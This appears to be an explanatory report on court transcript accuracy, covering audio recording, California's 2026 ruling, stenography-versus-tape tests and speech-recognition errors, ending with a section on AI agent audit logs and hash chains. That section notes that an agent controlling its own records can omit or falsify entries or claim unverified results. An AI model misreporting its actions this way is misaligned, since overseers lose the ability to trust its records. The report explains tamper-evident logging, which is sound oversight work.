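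U.S. Courts suggests that the equipment's operator label an attended recording "Certified by operator to be true and correct" and sign it. Some courts found this paperwork redundant and let operators certify a recording by logging in with their own password and uploading the file. U.S. Courts accepts this and recommends that each operator sign a copy of the policy to show that they intend their uploads to count as certified. The login is evidence of who uploaded the file, but it isn't evidence that anyone listened to it.

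If someone orders a transcript, a transcriber, who need not have been at the hearing, certifies that it matches the official recording. If a microphone failed to pick up a witness's answer, the answer would be missing from the transcript even if the operator and the transcriber both certified their work in good faith.

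## Audio recording in court, with and without an operator

A court reporter who can't hear a witness can stop the hearing and ask for the answer again. Recording equipment keeps running even when a witness is inaudible, so unless someone notices during the hearing, the problem goes undiscovered until someone types the transcript months later.

### From the microphone to the file

A courtroom with recording equipment usually has separate microphones for the judge, the witness and each side's lawyers. The equipment often records each microphone on its own channel, so a listener can later turn up a quiet witness without making the lawyers louder too. The court keeps the file, though nobody may ever listen to it if there is no appeal.

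In attended recording, the operator tests the sound before the hearing by speaking into each microphone and playing the recording back. During the hearing, a careful operator listens through headphones to what the machine is recording. This is a better check than listening to the room, since everyone in court may hear a witness clearly even when the witness's microphone isn't working.

The operator also types notes with the time beside each one. Here is an invented example from a dispute between a landlord and a tenant:

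```
10:14:05  Ms Ortiz (tenant's lawyer) questions witness
10:14:20  Witness: Dani Krzyzewski (spelling confirmed)
10:16:12  Lawyers approach the judge's bench
10:17:30  Witness nods; judge asks for a spoken answer
```

A typist can use these notes to work out who is speaking and how to spell the witness's name. The operator can use them to find an answer quickly if the judge wants to hear it again. The last entry also records the nod, which a microphone can't pick up.

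If two lawyers talk over each other, the operator can also ask the judge to make them take turns, so that the recording captures their words when they repeat them. KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026) notes that court reporters train to do this. It has to be done during the hearing, because software can later amplify faint speech but can't recover an answer that no microphone picked up.

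Unattended recording loses all of this. A clerk or an automatic schedule starts the machine, and the typist may be the first person to listen closely. Without speaker notes, the typist has to guess from voices and context which of three lawyers made an objection.

Some arrangements fall between recording with an operator and recording without one. One operator may monitor several courtrooms from a control room, and miss crosstalk in one while dealing with a dead microphone in another. In the 2026 California case that Guerrero decided, several reporters and a family lawyer complained that the court staff who monitored the equipment had other duties and did not focus on the recording. Even with a clerk in the room, a recording is arguably unattended if the clerk is also marking exhibits and writing the minutes.

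### What an absent typist can swear to

A typist who was not at the hearing can vouch only that the transcript matches the recording. They can't swear that the machine was on from the start, or that the room was quiet whenever the recording is silent. If the operator's notes name the wrong speaker, the typist will probably repeat the mistake.

When speech is unintelligible, an honest typist writes "inaudible", so the reader can see where the gap is. A recording that stopped and restarted is more dangerous, because the audio may run from one sentence into another with no sign to the typist that anything is missing.

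California still gives these transcripts the same initial weight as a reporter's. Under the *California Rules of Court 2026*, a properly certified transcript of an official recording is "prima facie a true and complete record" of the proceedings it covers and satisfies any legal requirement for a reporter's transcript. The typist can't tell whether the recording is complete, so the state's *Rules Relating to the Superior Court Appellate Division* require the clerk to notify the person appealing, in writing, if any part of the proceedings was not recorded or cannot be transcribed. That person has ten days to choose whether to proceed without that part or use another form of record.

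Software can now produce a rough transcript much faster than a person can. The Los Angeles court's official provider offers audio with machine-generated text, but For The Record's *The Superior Court of California, Los Angeles County* warns customers that the text may contain inaccuracies and can't serve as a certified transcript.

Audio has a clear advantage over shorthand because almost anyone can check it. In *Carter*, the drug trial whose reporter had misread "whereupon" as "where Bob", a clear recording would probably have settled the matter quickly. But Shanna Gray, vice president of the Los Angeles County Court Reporters Association, told LAist that there is an established procedure for challenging a reporter's transcript, while people can do nothing about a problem with one made from a recording. Her claim about recordings seems too strong, because courts can correct a record that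 is only "prima facie" true, and the audio would be good evidence for the correction.

But the litigant has to be able to get the audio, and California's counties differ on whether they release it. Santa Clara County Superior Court sells copies for $10 a disc, according to its *Reporter Transcripts & Electronic Recordings* page, and Alameda County Superior Court charges $25 for each hearing date. Sonoma County Superior Court does not release audio, according to its *Requests to transcribe electronically recorded proceedings*. It puts a plus sign in the minutes where a reporter's initials would go, and people can then request a transcript. Someone who suspects that the typist misheard "can't" as "can" has no easy way to check the recording.

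### How recordings fail

*Representative Cases of Electronic and Digital Recording Failures*, a list on TheJCR, the website of the National Court Reporters Association's magazine, describes nine cases. In some, the equipment recorded nothing, and in others, nobody could make out the recorded speech.

The best-known case is *State of Wisconsin v. Brooks*. Darrell Brooks drove into a Christmas parade in Waukesha, killing six people and injuring 62. Sixteen days earlier he had been under arrest, accused of driving into the mother of his child, and a court had then released him on bail. According to TheJCR, the Milwaukee County court could not supply a transcript of the bail hearing because of a technical malfunction. There is therefore no verbatim record to check whether the bail decision was reasonable given what the court heard. TheJCR does not explain what broke or whether anyone was monitoring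 the equipment.

In *City of Bothell v. Wu* (2017), court staff discovered at the end of an assault trial in Washington State that the equipment had recorded none of it. According to TheJCR, an installation error caused the fault, which went undetected for ten days. The court ordered a mistrial, and Diane Wu had to sell her business to pay for the second trial. Staff would probably have found the problem on the first day if they had listened to a minute of audio, as federal reporters do before they sign a playback certificate.

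Poor acoustics can also spoil a recording even when the equipment works as intended. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Washington court moved the two-day trial of Jason Waits to a former church with bad acoustics so that people could keep their distance. TheJCR reports that the transcript contained more than 2,000 "inaudible" notations, and that the typist could later fill in only about a quarter of them, leaving some 1,500. If the court sat for six hours a day, the remaining gaps averaged about two a minute. The state's supreme court held that the prosecution was responsible for reconstructing the record, with help from both sides.

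An unmarked gap can do more damage than any of these. In a California domestic violence case, a firm used a digital recording for a remote deposition and delivered a transcript missing about 55 pages of testimony. According to TheJCR, the gap at one point fell between a question and its answer, so the witness seemed to admit damaging allegations. The trial court accepted the transcript. The firm admitted the omission only six days before the trial resumed, and the judge refused to strike the transcript and denied the witness's request for a restraining order.

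An operator doesn't always help. Peter Eglick, a lawyer, stated in a declaration that the operator at one deposition could not read testimony back or play it. The lawyers had to wait for a stenotype reporter.

TheJCR's list shows that these failures happen and can be serious, but it gives no failure rate. By its own description it is not exhaustive, and it leaves out both the hearings that courts recorded without trouble and failures by reporters, such as the Oklahoma transcripts that never arrived. NCRA's members also compete with recording for work, and almost every case on the list ends with the claim that a stenotype reporter would have prevented the problem. That is very plausible for the Bothell trial, but less so for *State v. Yates* (2018), a North Carolina case in which, according to the list's summary, an equipment malfunction prevented a court reporter from producing the full transcript.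 Finding out which method fails more often requires using both at the same hearings, as a federal experiment did in 1983.

### California's ban on recording

California has argued about recording in court for decades. Court reporters in Los Angeles went to court in the early 1990s to stop it. In August 1993, a judge concluded that without the legislature's approval, only an official reporter could transcribe superior court proceedings, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Los Angeles County Court Reporters Assn. v. Superior Court* (1995). A lawyer for the state told the California Supreme Court in 2026 that the current ban on recording dates from 2004, according to Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026).

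Section 69957 of California's Government Code lets courts record misdemeanours, infractions and civil cases worth up to about $35,000 if no reporter is available. It bans recording in all other cases, including divorce, child custody, restraining orders and larger civil claims. The text published by the state legislature even forbids unofficial recordings to help a judge take notes.

The one exception is that courts may record some temporary and junior judges to monitor their performance, but nobody may use those recordings for any other purpose. A court could therefore have a recording of a custody hearing that neither parent could use on appeal.

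The ban matters more now because courts don't have enough reporters. The California Access to Justice Commission found that in the year to March 2024, courts provided no means of creating an official transcript in over a million civil, family and probate hearings and trials. Some litigants may have hired their own reporter, but the Commission estimated that in more than 70 percent of these proceedings litigants had no access to an official transcript. Santa Clara alone reported nearly 290 such hearings a day in 2024. Many take place in rooms that already have approved recording equipment, as California Courts (2025) pointed out to legislators.

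A litigant with no court reporter could hire one, postpone the hearing or go ahead without a record. Hiring one can cost more than $3,000 a hearing, according to a CalMatters report in The Mendocino Voice (2026). Postponing can delay the hearing by months, and the court may have no reporter at the next hearing either. For someone seeking a restraining order or child support, that delay can be worse than losing the right to appeal. A legal aid lawyer in San Diego told the supreme court that more than half of their organisation's clients in this position went ahead without a reporter. One of the two groups that brought the 2026 case had turned away dozens of abuse survivors who wanted to appeal, because no verbatim record existed.

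### What reporters and courts say about the shortage

The courts say they can't find enough reporters. The Los Angeles court offers a $50,000 signing bonus and pays its employees $25,000 for referring a reporter, but it had 92 vacancies in August 2026. The courts put reporters' median pay with benefits above $200,000 statewide. Reporters also earn money from selling transcripts.

Reporters' associations and their union say that the courts caused much of the shortage through poor management and funding choices. They expect voice writers, remote reporting and easier licensing for people from other states to increase the supply. They also dispute that every county has a problem. One San Diego court reporter knew of no recent case in which the court had failed to meet a timely request from a litigant with a fee waiver. This seems to conflict with the legal aid lawyer's account.

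Both sides may be partly right. A bonus of that size suggests that Los Angeles is trying to hire, but its vacancies had fallen from 106 the previous summer, so some recruitment was working. Even if the courts were entirely to blame, a parent with a custody hearing next week would still have no transcript.

The legislature did not resolve the dispute. In 2023 the unions defeated a bill to allow recording in all civil cases. They then sponsored a bill to allow some recording for three years, but California Courts (2025) objected that its restrictions "seem designed to thwart" recording. That bill died in 2025, and an attempt to revive it in 2026 failed. The Service Employees International Union, which represents many reporters, and its affiliates have given at least $16.6 million to California politicians' campaigns since 2016. The union represents many other workers too, so the donations don't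 prove that money decided the outcome, but they help explain the union's influence.

On 5 September 2024 the Los Angeles County Superior Court issued its *General Order re Operation of Electronic Recording Equipment*, which let judges record hearings that section 69957 covered. The presiding judge, Samantha Jessner, doubted that there was "any valid justification" for denying people a transcript when the technology was available (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. County's top judge clears way for electronic recording in courts*, 2024).

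The order applied only if a judge found that the hearing involved a fundamental right or liberty, that a party wanted a transcript, and that neither a court-employed reporter nor an affordable private one was available. The judge also had to find that the issues were significant enough to need a verbatim record and that justice did not allow further delay. Santa Clara and Contra Costa soon issued similar orders. The Los Angeles reporters' association said in Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court to allow electronic recordings* that the court was using a crisis it had created to threaten access to good transcripts.

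### The ruling of 10 August 2026

The supreme court went further in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct.* It held unanimously that a court must provide a verbatim record to a litigant who asks for one and can't afford a private reporter. If no official reporter is available, the court must use electronic recording.

Guerrero relied on an old common-law power to excuse poor litigants from costs that would keep them out of court. California's judges had already used it to waive fees and even to grant an injunction without the bond that a statute appeared to require. Section 69957 doesn't mention people who can't pay, so Guerrero read into it an exception for them. Guerrero concluded that only the plainest language could take this power away, though reporters could reasonably object that the statute forbids recording in every case it doesn't list, and that the legislature had rejected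 proposals to relax it. The opinion also expressed "serious doubts" that the state constitution would let the legislature remove the power, so trying to reverse the decision by statute would be risky.

The ruling is broader than the 2024 orders because it applies whether or not a fundamental right is at stake and covers people who can pay ordinary court fees but can't afford a private reporter. Guerrero expected that group to be large.

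The court did not decide which method is more accurate. Reporters had submitted declarations that microphones miss some speakers and that significant parts of recordings are unintelligible. In a footnote, Guerrero declined to weigh the risks and benefits of each method, writing that a recording "is better than no record at all". She cited the experience of federal courts, other states and California's own lesser cases as evidence that recording can be useful, and she expected standard procedures and safeguards to reduce concerns about accuracy. This is a sensible basis for the decision, since these litigants would usually have had no record otherwise. But it is poor evidence about quality, because the four superior courts did not contest the petitioners' facts and nobody tested the reporters' declarations at a trial.

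Both sides have claimed more from the ruling than the court decided. Scott Kronland, the reporters' lawyer, told the Daily Journal that recording is "an inferior method" that courts may use only when reporters are unavailable. He is right about the restriction in cases that section 69957 covers, where the ban still applies whenever a reporter can do the job, but calling recording inferior is his own view. The Coalition to Capture the Record, which campaigns for recording, correctly replied that the court had not treated recording as inferior or unreliable, though the court had not found the two methods equal either. Community Legal Aid SoCal, one of the groups behind the case, says that comparing them was the wrong question.

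### What courts have done since

The order names only Los Angeles, Santa Clara, Contra Costa and San Diego counties. Community Legal Aid SoCal explains that the court's interpretation of the law applies to every superior court in California, so other counties should comply too. Before the ruling, Alameda County Superior Court told people in family cases that it could not guarantee a reporter or the findings its own 2026 directive required for a recording. A county can no longer use those grounds to turn away someone who can't afford a reporter.

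Santa Clara withdrew its narrower 2024 order on 14 August, four days after the decision, and announced that it would follow the supreme court's opinion (*Rescission of General Order Regarding Electronic Recording in Specified Proceedings*, 2026). Los Angeles had a request process by early November. It lets people in certain cases ask for an official audio record if the court has no reporter and they can't afford a private one (Dangelantonio, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*, 2026). Litigants still have to ask, and the opinion did not directly address whether courts must tell them they can.

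Someone must also transcribe a recording before it can be used in most appeals. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), an analysis by a firm of appeal lawyers, notes that the Supreme Court has not decided when a litigant who can't pay is entitled to a free transcript. A parent who obtains a recording of a custody hearing may therefore have to pay for a transcript before an appeal court will consider what the judge said.

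## How accurate reporters, recordings and speech recognition proved in tests

In 1982, Congress ordered the main test of court reporters against recording equipment. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending, had told senators that tape recording would save about $13.6 million a year and give courts a better record. A past president of the United States Court Reporters Association had urged them to reject the idea outright. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, ran the test, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Stenographic and Audiotape Methods* (Greenwood, Horney and colleagues, 1983) reported the results.

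### The 1983 experiment

The Center put tape recorders in twelve federal courtrooms for about six months and recorded 4,213 hours of proceedings. Clerk's office staff ran the machines, listened through headphones and kept a log. They had up to five days of training, and only one had run courtroom recording equipment before. The usual court reporters, who had worked in federal courts for nine years on average, continued to make the official record.

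Whenever someone ordered a transcript from the reporter, the Center ordered a second one from a transcription company, whose typists worked from the tape and the log. Researchers sampled 2,483 pages from 82 cases, including a murder trial and several bilingual proceedings. Proofreaders marked every difference between the two versions.

Most of the differences were trivial. Legal assistants removed those that could not possibly matter, and 46 judges and lawyers, working in small panels, reviewed the other 6,781. They considered whether having one version rather than the other would affect, for example, deciding an appeal or planning a trial, and judged 744 differences likely to matter. The legal assistants then listened to the tape to find out which transcript was right.

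| Result of listening to the tape | Differences |
|---|---|
| Audio-based transcript right | 422 |
| Stenographic transcript right | 198 |
| Both wrong | 38 |
| Tape clear but speech ambiguous | 39 |
| Tape unintelligible | 23 |
| Not something a tape could settle, such as a spelling | 24 |

Where the two transcripts differed, the audio-based one was right more than twice as often as the reporter's. Greenwood and colleagues then counted the reporters as right wherever the speech was ambiguous or the tape unintelligible, and left out differences where both versions were wrong or that no tape could settle. Of the remaining 682 differences, the audio-based transcript was right in 62 percent and the reporter's in 38 percent.

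These percentages are shares of the disagreements, so they don't show how often either transcript was wrong. The table gives rough error rates. The stenographic transcripts had at least 460 important errors in 2,483 pages, or about one every five pages. The audio-based ones had at least 236, or about one every ten or eleven pages. The true numbers are probably higher, because the proofreaders could not spot a mistake that appeared in both versions. Some panel members also said many of the differences they had passed over were still intolerable in a court transcript.

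A separate count covered every difference, however small, on 680 of the pages, except stutters and false starts, which the typists were free to omit. The audio-based version matched the tape in 56 percent of the 5,717 differences and the stenographic version in 36 percent. Audio-based transcripts were clearly more accurate in eight of the eleven courts that supplied pages, stenographic ones were clearly more accurate in one, and the other two courts were about even.

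Reporters left out words more often than the typists did, 998 times to 582. But where their spellings differed, the reporter was right 142 times and the typist 35, perhaps because a reporter in the room can ask how to spell a name. Reporters made 99 mistakes about who was speaking and the typists made 104, which suggests that the typists could usually identify speakers from the operators' logs.

### Costs and breakdowns

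Greenwood and colleagues estimated that recording would cost the government $18,604 a year per courtroom in 1984, compared with $40,514 for a reporter. Almost all of the saving was in pay. Operators earned less than reporters and spent about 40 percent of their week on other office work, which the estimate did not count as a recording cost. A court without other work for its operators would have saved less. The estimate also left out most transcript costs, because the parties usually paid them.

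Audio-based transcripts also arrived faster. The companies delivered 83 percent of ordinary orders to the court within the 30-day limit, compared with 64 percent for reporters. Reporters may have sent the parties their copies before filing the court's, so the gap could be smaller than these figures suggest.

The equipment was less reliable than the transcripts suggest. Operators in eight of the twelve courts reported breakdowns that left some proceedings unrecorded. Most lasted a few minutes, but one court lost half a day of recording to a defective microphone, and another failed to record five sessions on five separate days. The hearings continued because the official reporters were still taking everything down. If the tape had been the official record, the judge would have had to stop the hearing until a backup machine was running.

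The operators noticed all of those faults at the time. In another court, one microphone was still off when a trial resumed after a recess, and the operator wasn't listening through the headphones. About twenty minutes of testimony went unrecorded before anyone noticed. The court later took the operator off recording duties.

### Whether the tape was a fair judge

The main weakness of the experiment is that accuracy was judged against the tape. The typists had worked from the same tape and could replay difficult passages as often as they liked. If a witness said "I did not see him" and the microphone missed the "not", the typist would leave it out, and the checker, hearing the same tape, would mark the reporter wrong for including it. Giving reporters the benefit of the doubt on unintelligible passages helps only if the checker can tell that something is missing.

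Earlier studies used different standards. A 1981 study in Utah treated the reporter's transcript as correct, so any mistake by the reporter was held against the typist who worked from the audio. It counted 107 errors and omissions in the typist's transcript of a single trial. A 1971 New York study appears to have used the same standard, and it also favoured the reporters.

Two Californian studies used the tape as the standard and reached opposite results. The Los Angeles study found in 1972 that reporters were more accurate in all but two of its test proceedings. The Sacramento study found in 1973 that the stenographic version contained most of the errors in 35 of 37 transcripts. Reporters did better in Los Angeles even when measured against a tape, so their worse performance in 1983 is harder to blame on the test method.

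The reporters' national association complained that the Sacramento researchers had changed the rules partway through and penalised reporters for tidying they had been told was optional. The 1983 count of every difference may have a milder version of this problem. Reporters expanded or contracted words, such as writing "do not" for "don't", 443 times, compared with 186 for the typists, and some of those changes may have been house style. House style is unlikely to explain much of the result for the 744 important differences, because judges and lawyers chose those for their effect on a case.

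All 29 reporters whom staff could identify also ran their own audio recorders, so they had the advantage of being able to correct their shorthand from a tape. The experiment therefore compared typists using a tape with reporters who had shorthand and probably a tape as well.

Greenwood and colleagues' study provides little evidence about unattended recording. They warn that their results did not come from "unsupervised audiotape recordings" and that the system could not be expected to perform well unless its operators had similar training. Cassette recorders have disappeared from courtrooms, so the study's costs and breakdown rates are now mainly of historical interest.

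### Court reporters and African American English

Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying While Black*, tested how well working court reporters transcribe African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In this dialect, "He don't be in that neighborhood" means he is not usually there. The reporters were certified as 95 or 98 percent accurate, depending on who certified them, but the certification exams did not cover dialects like this one.

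The researchers recruited 27 certified reporters in Philadelphia. Each transcribed 83 sentences, according to Defender Network, for a total of 2,241 transcriptions. According to the lead author's account, Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, the recordings were very loud and the sentences and voices came in random order. The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court and that the voices were like those they heard there. They often spent the last five seconds before the next sentence waiting.

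No reporter reached 95 percent. Their accuracy was 82.9 percent, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019), so they made more than three times as many errors as the exam allows. The errors changed what the speaker had said in 31 percent of the transcriptions, or about 700. In an example from Pulse Uganda's *Speaking Black Dialect in Courtrooms Can Have Striking Consequences*, one reporter turned the sentence about the neighbourhood into "We going to be in this neighborhood", which puts someone in a place where the speaker said he usually wasn't.

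The researchers also had the reporters paraphrase what they heard, and 67 percent of the paraphrases were inaccurate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). This suggests the reporters often misunderstood the sentence, which a better microphone would not fix. A recording would still help, because someone who knows the dialect could listen to it later. If the only record is shorthand, the notes already contain the reporter's misunderstanding.

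The test was small and came from one city. It also used separate sentences, whereas a reporter in court hears a witness at length, knows what the case is about and can ask for an answer to be repeated. But reporters ask only when they realise they have missed something, and the one who wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood" may not have realised, because the sentence made sense.

The researchers opposed using interpreters for speakers of the dialect and wanted certification exams to include the dialect instead. That seems the better remedy for reporters, though it would take years to reach those who are already licensed and never have to take another speed test.

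Private transcription services have a similar problem. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared human transcribers and AI on Black English and Standard American English. Humans and AI both made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that mattered legally.

### Speech recognition in 2026

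The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. It adds up the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions), then divides by the number of words that the speaker said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Error rates and the reporters' exams both count errors equally, whether or not they change the meaning. If a suspect says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" each have one error in four words, or an error rate of 25 percent, although only the second contradicts the alibi.

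Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, report that the best speech recognition systems on a public leaderboard have error rates of about 4.4 percent, just under the 5 percent that reporters' exams allow. The top system's error rate is about 2 percent when people read aloud and between 5 and 12 percent when they speak spontaneously. The higher range is more relevant to courts because witnesses do not usually read their answers.

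Harrington and colleagues then studied how the errors affect a transcript. They used five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, all with regional British accents. Each man wore his own microphone in a quiet room, so the recording conditions were better than most courtrooms can offer. The speech recognition software was CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's Whisper.

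The software made 1,341 errors, or about 10 percent of the transcripts. The researchers counted a run of wrong words as a single error, so the standard formula would probably give a higher figure. For example, the software heard "summer's" as "some of us", which the researchers counted as one error but the standard formula counts as three.

Most of the errors were substitutions, and 88.5 percent of those lost the original meaning. Half made no sense in context, so a careful reader would probably notice them. The more dangerous ones made sense and sounded like the real words but meant something else, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". These were 26.5 percent of the substitutions, or about three per minute of speech.

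The software made mistakes even with names it could clearly recognise. It transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, but also wrote "Baffin" and "Brazil". Such errors could matter in a court case where the name of a town is in dispute.

The 10 percent figure applies to one system and 13 speakers, and the best current systems would probably do better. The kinds of error are likely to change more slowly than the error rate, because these systems predict a probable sequence of words and so tend to produce fluent text even when the sound is unclear.

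Real recordings can be much harder to transcribe. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of speech recognition on audio from police body cameras, with background noise and people talking over one another. The software made 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in 484 words, an error rate of 32.4 percent, though a few minutes of speech is too small a sample for the exact rate to be reliable. Using software to clean up the sound before transcription made the errors worse, so a court that tries to rescue a bad recording this way may get a less accurate transcript.

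Error rates also vary between groups of speakers. Harrington and colleagues cite earlier research that linked worse results to age, ethnicity and accent, often because the training data contained too few speakers from the affected groups. A 2023 study by Harrington found more errors for speakers from West Yorkshire than for speakers of standard southern English. Most errors for the southern speakers were dropped words, while most for the Yorkshire speakers were substitutions, such as "Giza" for "dessert".

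### Invented and missing text

Speech recognition software can also add words that nobody said. Researchers call it hallucination when the software adds a long stretch of text unrelated to the speech, a known problem with Whisper. CrisperWhisper's developers say they have greatly reduced it. Harrington and colleagues found only one such error, a fifteen-word passage that the software wrote twice.

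The software handled unintelligible speech badly, however. The three researchers could not make out 69 passages. It wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. Some of the 57 guesses may have been right, but nobody can check them against the audio. In a different passage, the software left out eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words.

The typists in the 1983 experiment, by contrast, had written "(inaudible)" or "(indiscernible)" at 98 of the places that went to the panels. A transcript containing guesses looks more complete than one with marked gaps, and an error rate calculated only on intelligible speech would not reveal the difference.

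### How courts are using AI transcripts

One Ohio court uses AI to draft transcripts because requests for them were overwhelming its staff. A staff member then checks each draft against the recording. "Nothing is certified straight from AI," Judge Andrew Ballard told Court News Ohio in July 2025, adding that the technology was nowhere near accurate enough for a certified record. The best error rates now suggest that his assessment was too harsh for clear speech, but his rule still makes sense as a guard against plausible-sounding errors.

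The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises state courts, studied the benefits and risks of AI transcription in 2026. The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes the technology as a promising way to make transcripts more available and courts more accessible. It could help California's courts, which must now record more hearings, because those recordings need to be transcribed. The quality of an inexpensive transcript still depends on how well it is checked.

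The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that would create a task force to report within 18 months on whether speech recognition affects the accuracy of court transcripts. The task force would also examine whether the software alters the words of people with an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment.

Britain's Ministry of Justice is further along with its own tool, Justice Transcribe. The Justice AI Unit reports that early pilots in the immigration tribunal have reduced note-taking and sped up the preparation of decisions. According to Solicitor News, a minister said tests there in early 2025 had shown "strong accuracy". The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* reports that the ministry then planned to study whether the tool could meet the standard for Crown Court transcripts. "Strong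 accuracy" is hard to assess without a number. Harrington and colleagues note that the ministry's regular figures on the tool's use in probation meetings cover the number of meetings and the time saved, but not accuracy.

### Checking one record against another

Courts that use AI drafts rely on a person to catch the mistakes, but reading a transcript while listening can change what the listener hears, which makes mistakes harder to catch. Harrington and two colleagues had this problem when they corrected the drafts in turn. They missed several errors in the early rounds despite extensive training in phonetics. In a separate pilot study, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good.

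The 1983 experiment used a better method. The reporter and the typist each made a transcript without seeing the other's, and checkers listened to the tape wherever the two disagreed. The reporters spelled better, and the tape preserved words they had dropped, but the checkers needed the comparison to find either kind of mistake. A court could do something similar today by keeping the AI draft from the reporter until the reporter's own transcript was finished, then having someone play back the recording wherever the two differed.

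Comparing two transcripts catches errors only if the transcripts tend to go wrong in different places. Two Philadelphia reporters who had never learned what "don't be" means might write the same wrong sentence, and comparing their transcripts would not reveal the error. In that case, a listener who speaks the dialect would help much more than a second reporter with the same credential, if the court had kept the recording.

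## How AI agent logs are written and made tamper-evident

When the online shop's agent cancels order A-119, it can leave up to four records. The model may describe what it did, the harness logs the tool call, a gateway may log the outgoing request, and the order database stores the change. The shop could control all four, though an outside payment company would keep its own record of a refund. Cryptography can show whether anyone has changed a record since it was written, but the record's value still depends on what its writer could observe.

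### Who writes the entries

A model's own account is usually a closing message or a summary. It can give reasons in plain language, but the model has only the text that the harness passed to it. If the result of an order cancellation never came back, the model is guessing when it says the order is cancelled. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) warns that an agent in control of its own recording can also omit or falsify entries.

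The harness handles the prompts, the model's output and the tool calls, so its log usually contains the most information. But the log can miss what a tool does after the call. If the agent runs a script, the harness may log the command and the text the script returned, but not the websites it contacted.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tests a recorder that logs an agent's activity without changes to the agent's code. In ten scenarios, the recorder captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its overall completeness score was only about 65 percent because it does not yet capture some other kinds of event. A log can therefore contain every tool call and still lack much of what an investigator would want.

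A gateway is a separate program that the agent's requests pass through on their way to other services. It can log a request before forwarding it, and it can block it. It may never receive the customer's original message or the model's reasoning, and it doesn't record requests that take another route. Its log may also fail to show who sent a request. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a mail gateway's log of an email from a shared account, which does not establish whether the agent or a person sent it.

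The service that carries out a request has the best evidence of what the request did. The order database shows whether order A-119 was cancelled, whatever the model told the customer. It doesn't record why, and it covers only its own part of the task, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere for evidence of a refund. A service could also sign a receipt for each action, so that the agent's operator couldn't alter the service's response unnoticed.

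In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format, Sharif (2026) treats an agent's records of its own actions as weaker evidence. For agents whose identity an outside authority has verified, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". The company that configures the component might have such an incentive, though, so if a company runs its own gateway, the log is independent of the agent but not of the company.

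It also matters when the writer makes the entry. If the harness logs a safety check's approval of a payment only after the money has gone, the entry is poor evidence that the check could have stopped the payment. In August 2026 Sharif added a field that records whether the writer made each entry before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, an action that changes outside data needs one entry before it and another after it. In the shop's log, the request to cancel order A-119 would then be the first of a pair, and an investigator would notice that the second was missing. However, the writer fills in this field itself, so it could falsely label a late entry as an early one.

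### How a hash chain works

Most agent logs have no cryptographic protection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven widely used tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found none that made stored records tamper-evident. An administrator could change an entry in an ordinary database without leaving a trace. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is developing an alternative to these tools, but anyone can check the finding in the same documentation.

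The basic protection is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, normally written as 64 characters, whether the data is one word or a whole book. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find different data with the same SHA-256 hash. Software has to write each log entry in a fixed format before hashing it, because even an extra space would change the hash.

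In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif's format defines this as:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N−1))

Here is the shop's log as a chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The log does not need to store the last column, since a checker can calculate it from the entry.

```
   ENTRY                              PREVIOUS   HASH OF THIS ENTRY
1  find_orders   customer=4471        none       3f9a
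2  result        A-118, A-119         3f9a       b27c
3  cancel_order  A-119                b27c       58e1
```

Suppose a shop employee wants the cancellation to look justified and changes entry two to "A-118, A-119 (duplicate)". The hash of entry two is now 90d4, but entry three still contains the old hash, b27c. A checker who recalculates the hashes finds the mismatch and knows the log has changed.

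The employee can repair this by putting 90d4 into entry three, which changes that entry's hash from 58e1 to e6a2. All three entries are now consistent, and the chain passes. A longer log offers little more protection, because software can recalculate thousands of entries in under a second.

If a customer or an auditor had saved the final hash, 58e1, before the edit, the repair would fail. The altered log ends in e6a2, and the employee cannot make it end in 58e1 without restoring the original text. The saved hash is called a checkpoint, and it is enough on its own to reveal a change to any entry up to that point.

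These checks do not reveal an action that the harness never logged, such as the refund described earlier. The chain still ends in 58e1 and passes every check, including a comparison with the checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that combines chains with stronger tools, and states that completeness is not one of the recorder's goals.

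### What a digital signature adds

The employee could rebuild the chain because calculating a hash needs no secret, but making a digital signature requires a private key, which the signer's software keeps secret. Anyone can have the matching public key. The software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the entry's hash, and a checker uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the entry. The test fails if someone has changed the entry or signed it with a different key.

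In Sharif's format, the signature also covers the previous entry's hash, so an intruder who edited entry two would have to sign entries two and three again, which requires the private key. But if the shop holds the key, it could edit the entry and sign both again itself. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges the same weakness in NovaFabric, where whoever keeps the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

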